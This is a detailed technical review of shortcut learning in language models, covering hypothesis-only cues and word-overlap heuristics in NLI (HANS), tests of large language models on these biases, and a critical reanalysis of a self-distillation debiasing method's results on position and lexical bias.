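Suppose a dataset has 30,000 hypotheses, 10,000 for each label. "Nobody" occurs in 200 of them: 180 contradictions, 10 entailments and 10 neutral hypotheses. For contradiction, *p*(*w*, *l*) is 180/30,000, or 0.006, *p*(*w*) is 0.0067 and *p*(*l*) is 1/3. The ratio of *p*(*w*, *l*) to *p*(*w*)*p*(*l*) is 2.7, and its natural logarithm is 0.99. Seeing "nobody" raises the probability of a contradiction from 33% to 90%.

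PMI can be misleadingly high for rare words. If "accordion" occurs only five times and happens to be in a contradiction each time, its PMI is log 3, or 1.10, which is higher than that of "nobody". Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to every count. This lowers the PMI of "nobody" to 0.52, with counts of 280, 110 and 110, and that of "accordion" to 0.03, with counts of 105, 100 and 100.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) directly uses *p*(*l* | *w*), the probability of a label given a word, and leaves out words that occur fewer than five times. In its SNLI counts, "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in contradictions, and "sleeping" occurs 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions.

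But such words are rare. Of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction, even the most common occurs in only 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. To measure the combined effect of all these cues, both teams trained models on the hypotheses alone.

### Classifying hypotheses without their premises

A hypothesis-only model learns to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. If hypotheses contained no information about their labels, it could do no better than the majority baseline, which always predicts the most common label.

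Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and two-word sequences. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the genres it had trained on (baseline 35.4%) and 52.3% on new genres (baseline 35.2%).

Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network, InferSent, on the hypotheses of ten datasets. The table gives its accuracy on the test sets, except for MultiNLI, where they used the development set.

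| Dataset | How its makers built it | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote the hypotheses | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | People wrote the hypotheses | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SciTail | People labelled existing pairs | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | People labelled existing pairs | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| ADD-1 | People labelled existing pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | People labelled existing pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 |
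| MPE | People labelled existing pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| SPR | Converted from another task | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | Converted from another task | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | Converted from another task | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The model beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets, by the widest margin on SNLI, which fits the explanation from writers' habits. But trigger words weren't the only cause. FN+ contains sentences in which a program replaced one word, and bad replacements often produced bad grammar. Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses from each class that the model had labelled correctly, and found that 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those not entailed.

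In SPR, some hypotheses state that a participant in an event was sentient. Anyone can guess without reading the premise that this is true of "experts" and false of "the campaign". Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge isn't strictly wrong, although it makes the premise unnecessary.

A hypothesis-only score above chance proves that the data contain a cue, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small ELECTRA model scored 89.4% on SNLI with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. The paper concludes that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations, but a model that reads the premise could answer the same questions by reasoning.

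Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into those that fastText had labelled correctly (easy) and those it hadn't (hard). Three models trained on full SNLI pairs scored 92.4–93.4% on the easy items and 69.4–72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on the cues. But the hard items probably include ambiguous or mislabelled pairs, which would also lower the scores.

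Deleting the easy items from the training data would not solve the problem either. If we delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a cue for the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing cues across labels instead.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

The quickest way to write an entailed hypothesis is to delete words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. If the three labels are equally common, about 96% of hypotheses that use only premise words are entailments. PMI between single words and labels doesn't detect this cue, because overlap depends on both the premise and the hypothesis.

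McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, describe three versions of the shortcut:

- The lexical overlap heuristic assumes that a premise entails every hypothesis made up of its words.
- The subsequence heuristic assumes that it entails every unbroken stretch of its words.
- The constituent heuristic assumes that it entails every complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure.

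The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap. Each of them gives the wrong label for one of these pairs:

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

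In the first pair, every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, so the overlap rule gives "entailment". This label is wrong because, in the premise, the actor paid.

MultiNLI's training data contain few examples that would teach a model not to use the rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that support it and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could classify them correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation.

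#### How HANS breaks the heuristics

To test for the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. For each heuristic, five templates produce pairs where it gives the right label and five produce pairs where it gives the wrong one. A model that follows the heuristics would score 100% on the first half and 0% on the second. The vocabulary keeps models from using plausibility to guess the label, because a doctor is about as likely to pay an actor as the reverse. HANS has only two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment, and random guessing scores 50%.

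The team then tested four models that had trained on MultiNLI. The scores are percentages.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailment | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM (reads the words in order) | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN (uses grammatical structure) | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
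| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT failed on every pair of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". It did better on some other templates, scoring 50% on clauses after words like "if" and "unless".

The sentences are tricky for people too. After McCoy and colleagues excluded crowd workers who failed simple control questions, the rest averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models do much worse on one than the other.

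HANS doesn't isolate the effect of word overlap, because its hypotheses consist of words from their premises and it has no similar pairs with low overlap for comparison. A model that answered "entailment" for any short, unfamiliar sentence would get the same scores as one that relied on overlap.

#### Repairing the training data

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, about 8% of its original size, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS. This suggests that the original training data were the main problem, though BERT could have memorized the templates. When they held some templates back from training, BERT did well on several of them but got every entailed passive sentence wrong. The training data still included passives that weren't entailed, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut about passives.

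A separate dataset contains comparisons, such as the premise that one cat is not nastier than some dog. On this dataset, the extra training raised accuracy on short non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%.

Ordinary fine-tuning still gives BERT this bias. In *UNMASK* (2026), it scored 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS. Product-of-experts training raised the score to 54.3% when the bias model used cues found by the UNMASK method, although results varied widely over three runs. With cues from single-word PMI, the score was 40.1% in one run, which is surprising because single-word PMI can't represent word overlap. Perhaps correcting for trigger words also makes BERT less likely to predict "entailment" in general.

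Correcting one cue can also worsen the bias from another. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), accuracy on HANS fell from 59.0% to 56.6% after the first correction and reached 62.3% after six.

### Tests of large language models

Large language models usually do NLI from a prompt, without fine-tuning on MultiNLI. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight of them on samples from HANS. To test for trigger words more directly than with a hypothesis-only model, they added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to MultiNLI hypotheses, which introduces a negation but shouldn't change the right label. The table shows accuracy without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

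| Model | MultiNLI | With added negation | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 54.3 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 76.2 | 53.1 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 39.8 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7 | 52.4 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

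GPT-4 solved the plain overlap pairs that BERT had failed on. It was less reliable on subsequences, where it scored 95.8% on entailments and 73.5% on non-entailments, so it probably still used the overlap shortcut to some extent. Llama 2 13B behaved almost exactly as the subsequence and constituent heuristics predict.

With the added negation, GPT-4's accuracy fell 31 points and it answered "contradiction" more often. But the trigger word may explain less than half of the drop, because strange extra text without any negation, such as "and red is red" repeated five times, also lowered GPT-4's accuracy, to 67.4%. Two of the six negation phrases, about history never changing and nothing coming from nothing, aren't tautologies, so a careful reader could answer "neutral". Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy with added negation slightly, from 54.3% to 58.3%, or to 67.3% when combined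 with worked examples.

#### Newer models on NLI

*Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) tested three newer open models on HANS without step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-235B scored 76.2%, Gemma 3 27B 73.7% and Llama 3.1 8B 65.5%. These overall scores are well above chance, but they don't show how many of the errors were false entailments.

Scores on HANS also depend heavily on later training. In *C2PO*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in several ways and got scores ranging from 51.2% to 99.6%. Their own method scored highest, but its training data included examples based on HANS, so the result may partly reflect familiarity with the templates.

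Sun, Kan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 for bias on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. They picked 3,000 pairs whose sentences were very similar in meaning, with equal numbers of each label. An unbiased model should answer "entailment" for about 33.3% of them, but GPT-5.1 did so for 40.7%. On pairs with low similarity, it did so for 24.7%. They report a bias in the same direction for word overlap. The seven-point excess on high-similarity pairs is far smaller than BERT's bias on HANS, though the two tests aren't directly comparable.

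They also built a benchmark that combines up to five cues for "entailment", including high word overlap, a short hypothesis and words like "might". The best model on the five-cue version, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 61.1% without extended reasoning and 63.4% with it. GPT-5.1 scored 55.8% and 57.1%.

These low scores are weak evidence of lexical bias. In the neutral items, the premise describes someone with a unisex name, such as Alex the constable, and the hypothesis begins with "He". The benchmark counts the pair as neutral because Alex could be a woman, but most readers would assume that "he" is Alex. A third of the items are neutral, so a model that always made this assumption but was otherwise correct would score 67%.

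*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a better measure of overlap in a recent model. Its program generates logical arguments from random sentences, and models judge whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given the argument. True and false statements repeat a proposition from the argument, while uncertain ones come from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that a simple rule based on this overlap and on negation phrases gets 71.8% of the items right without any reasoning. They then rescored each model on the items the rule gets wrong.

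| | All items | Items the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.6 | 49.1 |
| People | 73.0 | 77.8 |

GPT-5.5 lost only 5.6 points, about two of them because the second column has fewer "uncertain" items, on which the model is most accurate. DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3 lost about 15 points each. People did slightly better on the items where the rule fails, which suggests that those items aren't inherently harder, but there were only 126 human answers.

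Word overlap may also make models look better than they are. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on NLI pairs with metaphors tended to be lower when the two sentences had less word overlap. Accuracy also tended to be lower for longer sentences, so overlap may not be the cause. New datasets still contain this cue. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian cultures, guessing from overlap alone scores 54.1% on the normal test set and 39.7% on a harder one.

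#### Trigger words in ordinary prompts

Trigger words can also mislead models outside NLI. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) tested whether Llama-70B could extract a patient's drug use from clinical notes. The model wrongly inferred drug use in 66.2% of the notes that recorded alcohol use, compared with 28.8% of those that didn't. For notes with and without recorded smoking, the rates were 61.1% and 29.8%.

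Three worked examples in the prompt lowered the error rate to 48.3% for notes with alcohol use and to 11.7% for notes without it. The gap between the two rates hardly changed (37.4 points before, 36.6 after). The examples made the model more cautious without weakening its association between alcohol and drugs. For smoking, however, the gap shrank from 31.4 to 18.4 points.

Wording can affect a model without pointing to any particular answer. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes a search for prompts unrelated to the task. The best of these prompts worked about as well as standard prompting methods on seven benchmarks, with models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. This effect differs from lexical bias, because a cue for one fixed answer couldn't raise accuracy across such varied questions.

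None of these tests includes GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, so it is unknown how much lexical bias the newest models have. GPT-5.5's small loss on JustLogic suggests that the overlap shortcut is weak in strong models. There is no comparable result for trigger words, because the clearest experiment, which added a negation, tested no model newer than GPT-4. None of the tests moves a trigger word within the prompt, which would be necessary to check Liu and colleagues' claim that such a word is a positional cue.

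## One test of all three biases on eight datasets

Liu and colleagues tested one generative model for lead bias, relative position bias and lexical bias, and tried to reduce all three with a single method. They called the method ZOE in an earlier version of their paper and SOD in the final one. The tables below give the scores from the earlier version. The result for one dataset, Mutual, is very different in the final version.

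Their base model was FlanT5-large, an encoder-decoder with about 780 million parameters that Google had already trained to follow instructions. For each task, they fine-tuned it on 500 examples from the biased split, used up to 250 more biased examples to choose the best checkpoint, and tested that checkpoint on both splits.

### How the datasets are split

| Dataset | Task | Items in the biased split | Biased test items | Non-biased test items |
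|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANARD | Question answering, question generation | Relative position 0 or 1 | 3,460 | 2,440 |
| CoQAR | Question answering, question generation | Relative position 0 or 1 | 3,222 | 4,873 |
| CNN/DM | Summarization | Reference close to the opening sentence | 1,421 | 5,000 |
| Newsroom | Summarization | Reference close to the opening sentence | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Doc2dial | Knowledge-based conversation | Reference close to the opening sentence | 2,000 | 5,000 |
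| Mutual | Knowledge-based conversation | Reference close to the opening sentence | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| SNLI | NLI | Contains specific words | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| QNLI | NLI | Contains specific words | 2,000 | 5,000 |

Relative position here means the distance, in sentences, from the previous answer. Newsroom has 1.3 million articles with summaries. Doc2dial has 4,800 conversations in which someone looks for information in a document, and Mutual has 8,860 dialogues based on English listening exams for Chinese students. QNLI pairs a question from SQuAD with a sentence from the passage, and the model decides whether the sentence contains the answer.

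The NLI splits are a mild test of lexical bias because the non-biased items lack the trigger words. A model that relies on those words has no cue on these items but isn't misled. HANS is a harsher test because its cue often indicates the wrong label.

### How SOD works

SOD uses the base model's own outputs as extra training material. Liu and colleagues reason that a model that hasn't yet been fine-tuned on the skewed data draws on all parts of a document, so its outputs should pull the fine-tuned model away from the shortcut. (Whether pretrained models really have little position bias is a separate question.) The method has three steps:

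1. The base model writes its own output for each training input. For question answering, summarization and knowledge-based conversation, the prompt contains only an instruction. For NLI it also contains worked examples, which would make the input too long in the other tasks. For question generation there are several prompts, each asking for a different kind of question, such as a "What" question.
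2. A filter removes poor outputs.
3. The model trains on the reference outputs and the remaining base-model outputs together.

For question generation, the filter removes questions of the wrong kind, dull ones such as "What is the title of the passage?" and incoherent ones. It detects incoherence by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. The rule in the paper is backwards, since it drops a question if the perplexity of any token falls *below* a threshold.

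For question answering, summarization and knowledge-based conversation, the filter removes outputs that have too little in common with the reference. Liu and colleagues say in one part of their paper that about 20% of outputs remain and in another that about 40% do, which would be 100 to 200 outputs per dataset.

This second filter works against the purpose of the method. Every reference in the training set comes from a favoured position. If the base model answers from a distant sentence, its answer will usually share few words with the reference, so the filter will remove it. The remaining answers should therefore have much the same skew as the references. Yet Liu and colleagues attribute SOD's success in question answering to training on outputs "from various positions".

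Their explanation makes more sense for question generation, where the filter doesn't use the reference. In one conversation about the cricketer Gautam Gambhir, the reference question is about what he did as captain and comes from the sentence after the previous answer (relative position 1). The base model generated questions about where he was born (−3) and whether he was in the Indian Premier League (−2).

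#### The training loss

With *x* for the input, *y* for the reference and *y*′ for the base model's output, the loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{target}}(x, y) + \alpha\, L_{\text{align}}(x, y')$$

For free text, both terms are the usual fine-tuning loss. The weight α is 0.1 for question answering, question generation and summarization, so the reference is weighted nine times as heavily as the base model's output. α is 0.2 for knowledge-based conversation and NLI.

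NLI needs a different second term, because the base model's output is just a label. Liu and colleagues take the base model's probabilities for the labels, rescale them to add up to 1 and set the correct label's to zero, since rewarding that label again would strengthen the bias. If *m* is the most probable label that remains and *s<sub>m</sub>* its probability under the base model, then

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\,s_m \log p(m \mid x)$$

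This term rewards the model for giving some probability to a wrong label. Suppose the base model gives 0.90 to "contradiction", 0.06 to "neutral" and 0.04 to "entailment". If the correct label is "contradiction", *m* is "neutral", and the two labels have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are in the same proportion, at 98.5% and 1.5%. If the correct label is "entailment", *m* is "contradiction", the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18, and the loss is lowest at 81.6% and 18.4%.

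So SOD makes the model less confident where the base model disagrees with the reference. This is close to label smoothing, a standard technique that sets the target probability of the correct label slightly below 1 in every example. SOD does almost nothing where the base model already relies on the same shortcut. If the base model gives contradiction a 90% probability because of the word "nobody", and the reference is a contradiction, the extra term has a weight of only 0.012.

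### Results

The scores are macro-accuracy for NLI and ROUGE-L for everything else, both multiplied by 100.

| Dataset and task | Base, biased | Base, non-biased | Fine-tuned, biased | Fine-tuned, non-biased | SOD, biased | SOD, non-biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANARD, answering | 34.0 | 17.3 | 67.5 | 20.8 | 65.7 | 21.9 |
| CoQAR, answering | 47.4 | 39.8 | 64.6 | 51.9 | 66.3 | 53.7 |
| CANARD, asking | 17.9 | 17.1 | 26.0 | 21.6 | 25.9 | 22.4 |
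| CoQAR, asking | 16.0 | 17.0 | 26.7 | 17.2 | 26.7 | 18.8 |
| CNN/DM | 22.3 | 11.6 | 26.9 | 16.8 | 27.1 | 17.3 |
| Newsroom | 35.1 | 20.0 | 51.1 | 19.8 | 50.9 | 21.3 |
| Doc2dial | 23.9 | 13.7 | 38.7 | 36.0 | 40.6 | 38.3 |
| Mutual | 23.9 | 21.6 | 58.8 | 54.7 | 57.4 | 56.3 |
| SNLI | 77.5 | 79.0 | 91.8 | 86.6 | 91.8 | 89.0 |
| QNLI | 90.3 | 88.3 | 93.0 | 89.8 | 93.3 | 91.3 |

On CANARD question answering, the base model scores about twice as high on the biased items as on the other split (34.0 against 17.3), so fine-tuning doesn't explain all of the fine-tuned model's 47-point gap between the splits. Questions about nearby sentences may be easier, or the base model may already prefer nearby text.

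On CNN/DM the gap even shrank, from 10.7 points before fine-tuning to 10.1 after. Any summarizer that mentions the main facts can more easily match a reference that closely resembles the opening sentence, so much of the gap comes from how the items were sorted.

#### Gains from fine-tuning

It is better to compare how much fine-tuning raised the score on each split.

| Dataset and task | Gain on biased items | Gain on non-biased items |
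|---|---|---|
| CANARD, answering | 33.5 | 3.5 |
| CoQAR, answering | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| CANARD, asking | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| CoQAR, asking | 10.7 | 0.2 |
| CNN/DM | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Newsroom | 16.0 | −0.2 |
| Doc2dial | 14.8 | 22.3 |
| Mutual | 34.9 | 33.1 |
| SNLI | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| QNLI | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The biased split gains more in 8 of 10 comparisons, including all four for relative position and both for lexical bias. On SNLI, for example, the base model did slightly worse on items with trigger words, but the fine-tuned model did five points better on them.

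The evidence for lead bias is much weaker. Newsroom is the only dataset where the biased split clearly gained more. The non-biased split gained more on CNN/DM and Doc2dial, and the two gains were nearly equal on Mutual. As a percentage of the base model's score, Mutual's gain was also larger on the non-biased split (153% against 146%).

Comparing gains also has a weakness, because it assumes that unskewed training would have helped both splits equally. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the usual length and style of the references, and one split may have more room to improve in this way. For example, the base model's replies on Doc2dial's non-biased items scored only 13.7. Unlike Ko and colleagues, Liu and colleagues didn't train a second model on a random sample, so nobody knows how well a model trained on 500 unskewed examples would have done on CANARD's distant answers.

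Training on skewed data raised non-biased scores in nine of the ten comparisons. In question generation on CoQAR, they kept rising with more training data, from 16.0 with 50 examples to 18.5 with 1,000. The shortcut mostly limited the improvement and rarely lowered scores.

Liu and colleagues report improvements on CoQAR of 34.7% for biased items and 8.6% for non-biased ones, but these figures don't follow from their table. For question answering, the table shows gains of 17.2 points on biased items and 12.1 on non-biased ones, or 36% and 30% of the base model's scores. For question generation, the gains are 10.7 and 0.2 points, or 67% and 1%. The quoted figures greatly overstate the contrast in question answering.

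### How much SOD helps

SOD scores 0.5 to 2.4 points higher than plain fine-tuning on non-biased items. In the final version of the paper, the range is about 0.4 to 2.3, except on Mutual. Scores on biased items change by −1.8 to +1.9 points, which supports the claim that SOD does little harm to performance.

These effects are small compared with the differences that SOD is meant to reduce. On CANARD question answering, the gain from fine-tuning was 30 points smaller on non-biased items than on biased ones, and SOD adds 1.1 points. In question generation on CoQAR, SOD adds 1.6 points, while doubling the training set from 500 to 1,000 examples without debiasing adds 1.3. With so few training examples, a different random sample could also change a score by about a point.

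Some of SOD's improvement isn't specific to bias. A method that weakens a shortcut should help non-biased items more than biased ones, but in question answering on CoQAR, SOD adds 1.8 points on non-biased items and 1.7 on biased ones. On Doc2dial, the gains are 2.3 and 1.9. In these two cases SOD seems to improve the model in general, perhaps by keeping it closer to the base model. The gains on QNLI, 1.5 and 0.3 points, better fit the explanation that SOD weakens a shortcut.

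Liu and colleagues also compared SOD with six other methods. They say that it consistently outperforms them, and it did have the best score on non-biased items in every dataset except Newsroom. Random-position training scored 22.0 on Newsroom's non-biased items, against 21.3 for SOD, but scored 3.6 points lower than plain fine-tuning on the biased ones. Several of the six methods weren't designed to reduce shortcuts. GenX, for example, uses a generative model to produce extractive summaries.

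Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) also use a model's own knowledge to reduce its position bias. In *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, they transfer knowledge between positions in long inputs, and report more even performance across positions in retrieval and reasoning. They address uneven use of long inputs rather than shortcuts learned from a skewed training set.

### Training without the filter

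Liu and colleagues also trained on all of the base model's outputs to see how much the filter matters. For NLI, they left out the step that removes the correct label. The table gives the change in score on non-biased items, in points, relative to plain fine-tuning.

| Dataset and task | SOD without the filter | SOD |
|---|---|---|
| CANARD, answering | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| CoQAR, answering | +1.8 | +1.8 |
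| CANARD, asking | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| CoQAR, asking | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| CNN/DM | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Newsroom | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| Doc2dial | −1.9 | +2.3 |
| Mutual | −1.2 | +1.6 |
| SNLI | +1.8 | +2.4 |
| QNLI | +0.3 | +1.5 |

On CNN/DM, Doc2dial and Mutual, the base model's unfiltered outputs made the fine-tuned model worse. SOD helped only after the filter had removed outputs that differed too much from the references. If the benefit came from the variety of positions in the base model's outputs, the unfiltered set should have helped more. Liu and colleagues reasonably reply that the unfiltered outputs also contain more mistakes, which outweigh the lower bias. But the experiment can't separate the two effects, so SOD may work mainly by adding correct paraphrases of the references.

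Question answering would be a useful test case, because there the filter should remove exactly the answers from unusual positions. But the scores with and without the filter are identical to the last decimal on both datasets and both splits. Either the filter removed nothing, which contradicts the survival rates of 20% or 40%, or the table repeats a row by mistake.

Outputs from other models gave mixed results. Answers from a larger model, T5-xlarge, raised the non-biased score to 39.1 on Doc2dial and 22.4 on CANARD question answering, but lowered it to 14.6 on CNN/DM, two points below plain fine-tuning. Answers from the smaller T5-base lowered the score on CANARD question answering to 19.9, also below plain fine-tuning.

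### Mutual as a multiple-choice test

In the final version of the paper, SOD raises the non-biased score on Mutual from 38.9 to 53.0. This 14-point gain is by far the largest in the study, but it may be unrelated to lead bias.

Mutual has no ordinary document, so Liu and colleagues treat its list of four candidate replies as the document. The model has to produce the right reply. In their example, a man says that his manager praised his interpersonal skills. The right reply, which mentions the praise, is fourth in the list. The fine-tuned model chose the first, which consoles him for being bad at interpersonal skills, while SOD chose the right one.

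Favouring the first reply is a preference among options, like answering "A" too often in a multiple-choice test. The order of the four replies shouldn't affect the answer, so this bias is a failure of invariance as well as a possible shortcut. Shuffling the replies in the training data is a much simpler remedy than SOD, because it breaks the link between position and correctness without any examples from the non-biased split.

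It isn't clear that the fine-tuned model had this preference in the earlier version. If the right reply always came first in the biased split, copying the first reply would score 100 there. The model scored only 58.8, and nearly as much (54.7) on the non-biased items. Wrong replies in Mutual often resemble the right one, so the biased split may have included items where the first reply was similar to the reference but wrong.

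SOD's non-biased score is also 3.3 points lower in the final version than in the earlier one, so the larger gain comes entirely from the drop in plain fine-tuning's score, from 54.7 to 38.9.

### Problems with ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L is a poor measure of whether a model chose the right reply. In the example from Mutual, the wrong reply shares the sequence "you", "the", "manager", "you" with the right one. With equal weight on precision and recall, the wrong reply scores 0.25 even though it contradicts the conversation.

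The score can also rank a worse summary above a better one. One CNN/DM article is about talks between the United States and Libya, and its reference summary says that they "could result in compensation for past acts of state-sponsored terrorism by Libya". SOD's summary was "Nations hoping for deal in which Libya would compensate terrorism victims". This is a fair paraphrase, but it scores only 0.16 because its longest common subsequence with the reference has two words. The fine-tuned model wrote that the nations hoped for a deal to resolve all outstanding claims. Its summary scores 0.18, although it doesn't mention compensation or terrorism.

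The same example has a labelling error. Liu and colleagues trace the reference to the article's third sentence and the fine-tuned model's summary to the first, but the reference nearly copies the first sentence and the model quotes the third. The model therefore went wrong by not using the lead, although the example is meant to illustrate lead bias.

The Newsroom example is an article about the football player Joe Staley, and the reference summary repeats its second sentence. The fine-tuned model joined the opening sentence to part of the second and scored 0.45. SOD's summary drew on the eighth sentence, so it relied less on the beginning of the article, but it matched the reference less well and scored 0.14.

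In question generation, most good questions score badly because many different questions can be asked about the same document. For a passage about St. John's in Canada, the reference question is what year John Cabot arrived in the harbor. SOD generated "What is the second largest CMA in Atlantic Canada?" (a CMA is a metropolitan area), and the fine-tuned model generated "When was St. John's founded?" Both are sensible, but SOD's question scores 0.22 because it shares "what" and "in" with the reference, while the fine-tuned model's scores zero. An improvement of 0.8 or 1.6 points could therefore come from more questions starting with the same word as the reference, and SOD's prompts directly affect which words the training questions start with.

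Liu and colleagues divided Doc2dial by closeness to the opening of the document, to test for lead bias, but their example illustrates relative position bias. When asked about signing up for Medicare Part B, the fine-tuned model repeated the previous reply, which came from the tenth sentence of the document, although the right answer was in the eighth. Liu and colleagues also describe this error by its relative position.

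### What FlanT5 had already seen

Some of the datasets on which Liu and colleagues tested FlanT5 were probably already in its training data. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes FlanT5's instruction data as a combination of several older collections, with more than 1,800 tasks. One of these collections, from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), includes both SNLI and QNLI in its NLI group. Another part of the data contains e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations, according to the list of datasets in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025).

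The scores also support this. Wei and colleagues trained a 137-billion-parameter model on instructions that included no NLI data, so that they could test NLI as an unfamiliar task. Its average accuracy was 43.0% on SNLI and 59.6% on QNLI. With worked examples in the prompt, it was about 62% on both. FlanT5-large has less than a hundredth as many parameters, but it scored 77.5% to 79.0% on SNLI and 88.3% to 90.3% on QNLI before Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it.

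This matters because SOD's main claimed advantage is that it needs no non-biased examples. Wei and colleagues allowed up to 30,000 training examples per dataset. If FlanT5 saw that many from SNLI, that was sixty times as many as in the later fine-tuning, and many would have had no trigger words. Its outputs could then pass on what it learned from labelled, non-biased examples, so the SNLI and QNLI results don't show that SOD works without such examples. The older collection also includes summarization datasets, so the results for news may have the same problem.

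## Where position bias comes from and how scale and reasoning change it

There are two competing explanations of position bias. The first is that skewed fine-tuning data causes it and that pretrained models are fairly free of it. Liu and colleagues rely on this explanation, because SOD uses the base model's outputs to correct the fine-tuned model. The second is that the transformer's design causes it, in which case a model would have the bias before anyone fine-tunes it on a task.

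### The case against fine-tuning data

Liu and colleagues write that pretrained models are more robust to position bias, but the study they cite, *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021), tested word overlap, not position.

Utama and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, an encoder trained to fill in missing words. They turned natural language inference into the same task, as in "The managers near the scientist resigned? ___, the scientist resigned." An answer of "yes" counts as entailment, "maybe" as neutral and "no" as contradiction. This let them test the model before it had been trained on any labelled examples, and again after fine-tuning.

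| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 |
| After 512 examples per label | 84.3 | 54.8 |
| Same, with a penalty for changing parameters | 82.7 | 60.2 |

Fine-tuning improved the model on ordinary pairs but made it worse on HANS, where guessing scores 50%. On the HANS pairs that test lexical overlap, median accuracy fell below 10% when the overlap rule gives the wrong label and reached 100% when it gives the right one. Adding a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the new parameters and the original ones recovered most of the lost accuracy. Like SOD, the penalty works by keeping the model close to its starting point.

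The first explanation therefore has good support for lexical bias. For position bias, Liu and colleagues' only evidence is that their base model scored about twice as high on CANARD's nearby answers as on its distant ones. Ko and colleagues have better evidence. After training on all of SQuAD, BERT did equally well on early and late answers, so pretraining had left it with no lasting preference for either.

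### Position bias without task fine-tuning

The best-known evidence for the second explanation is from Nelson Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*. They gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Most models had a U-shaped accuracy curve, with higher accuracy when the passage was near the start or end than in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between the best and worst positions. With 20 or 30 passages, its accuracy at the worst position was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages.

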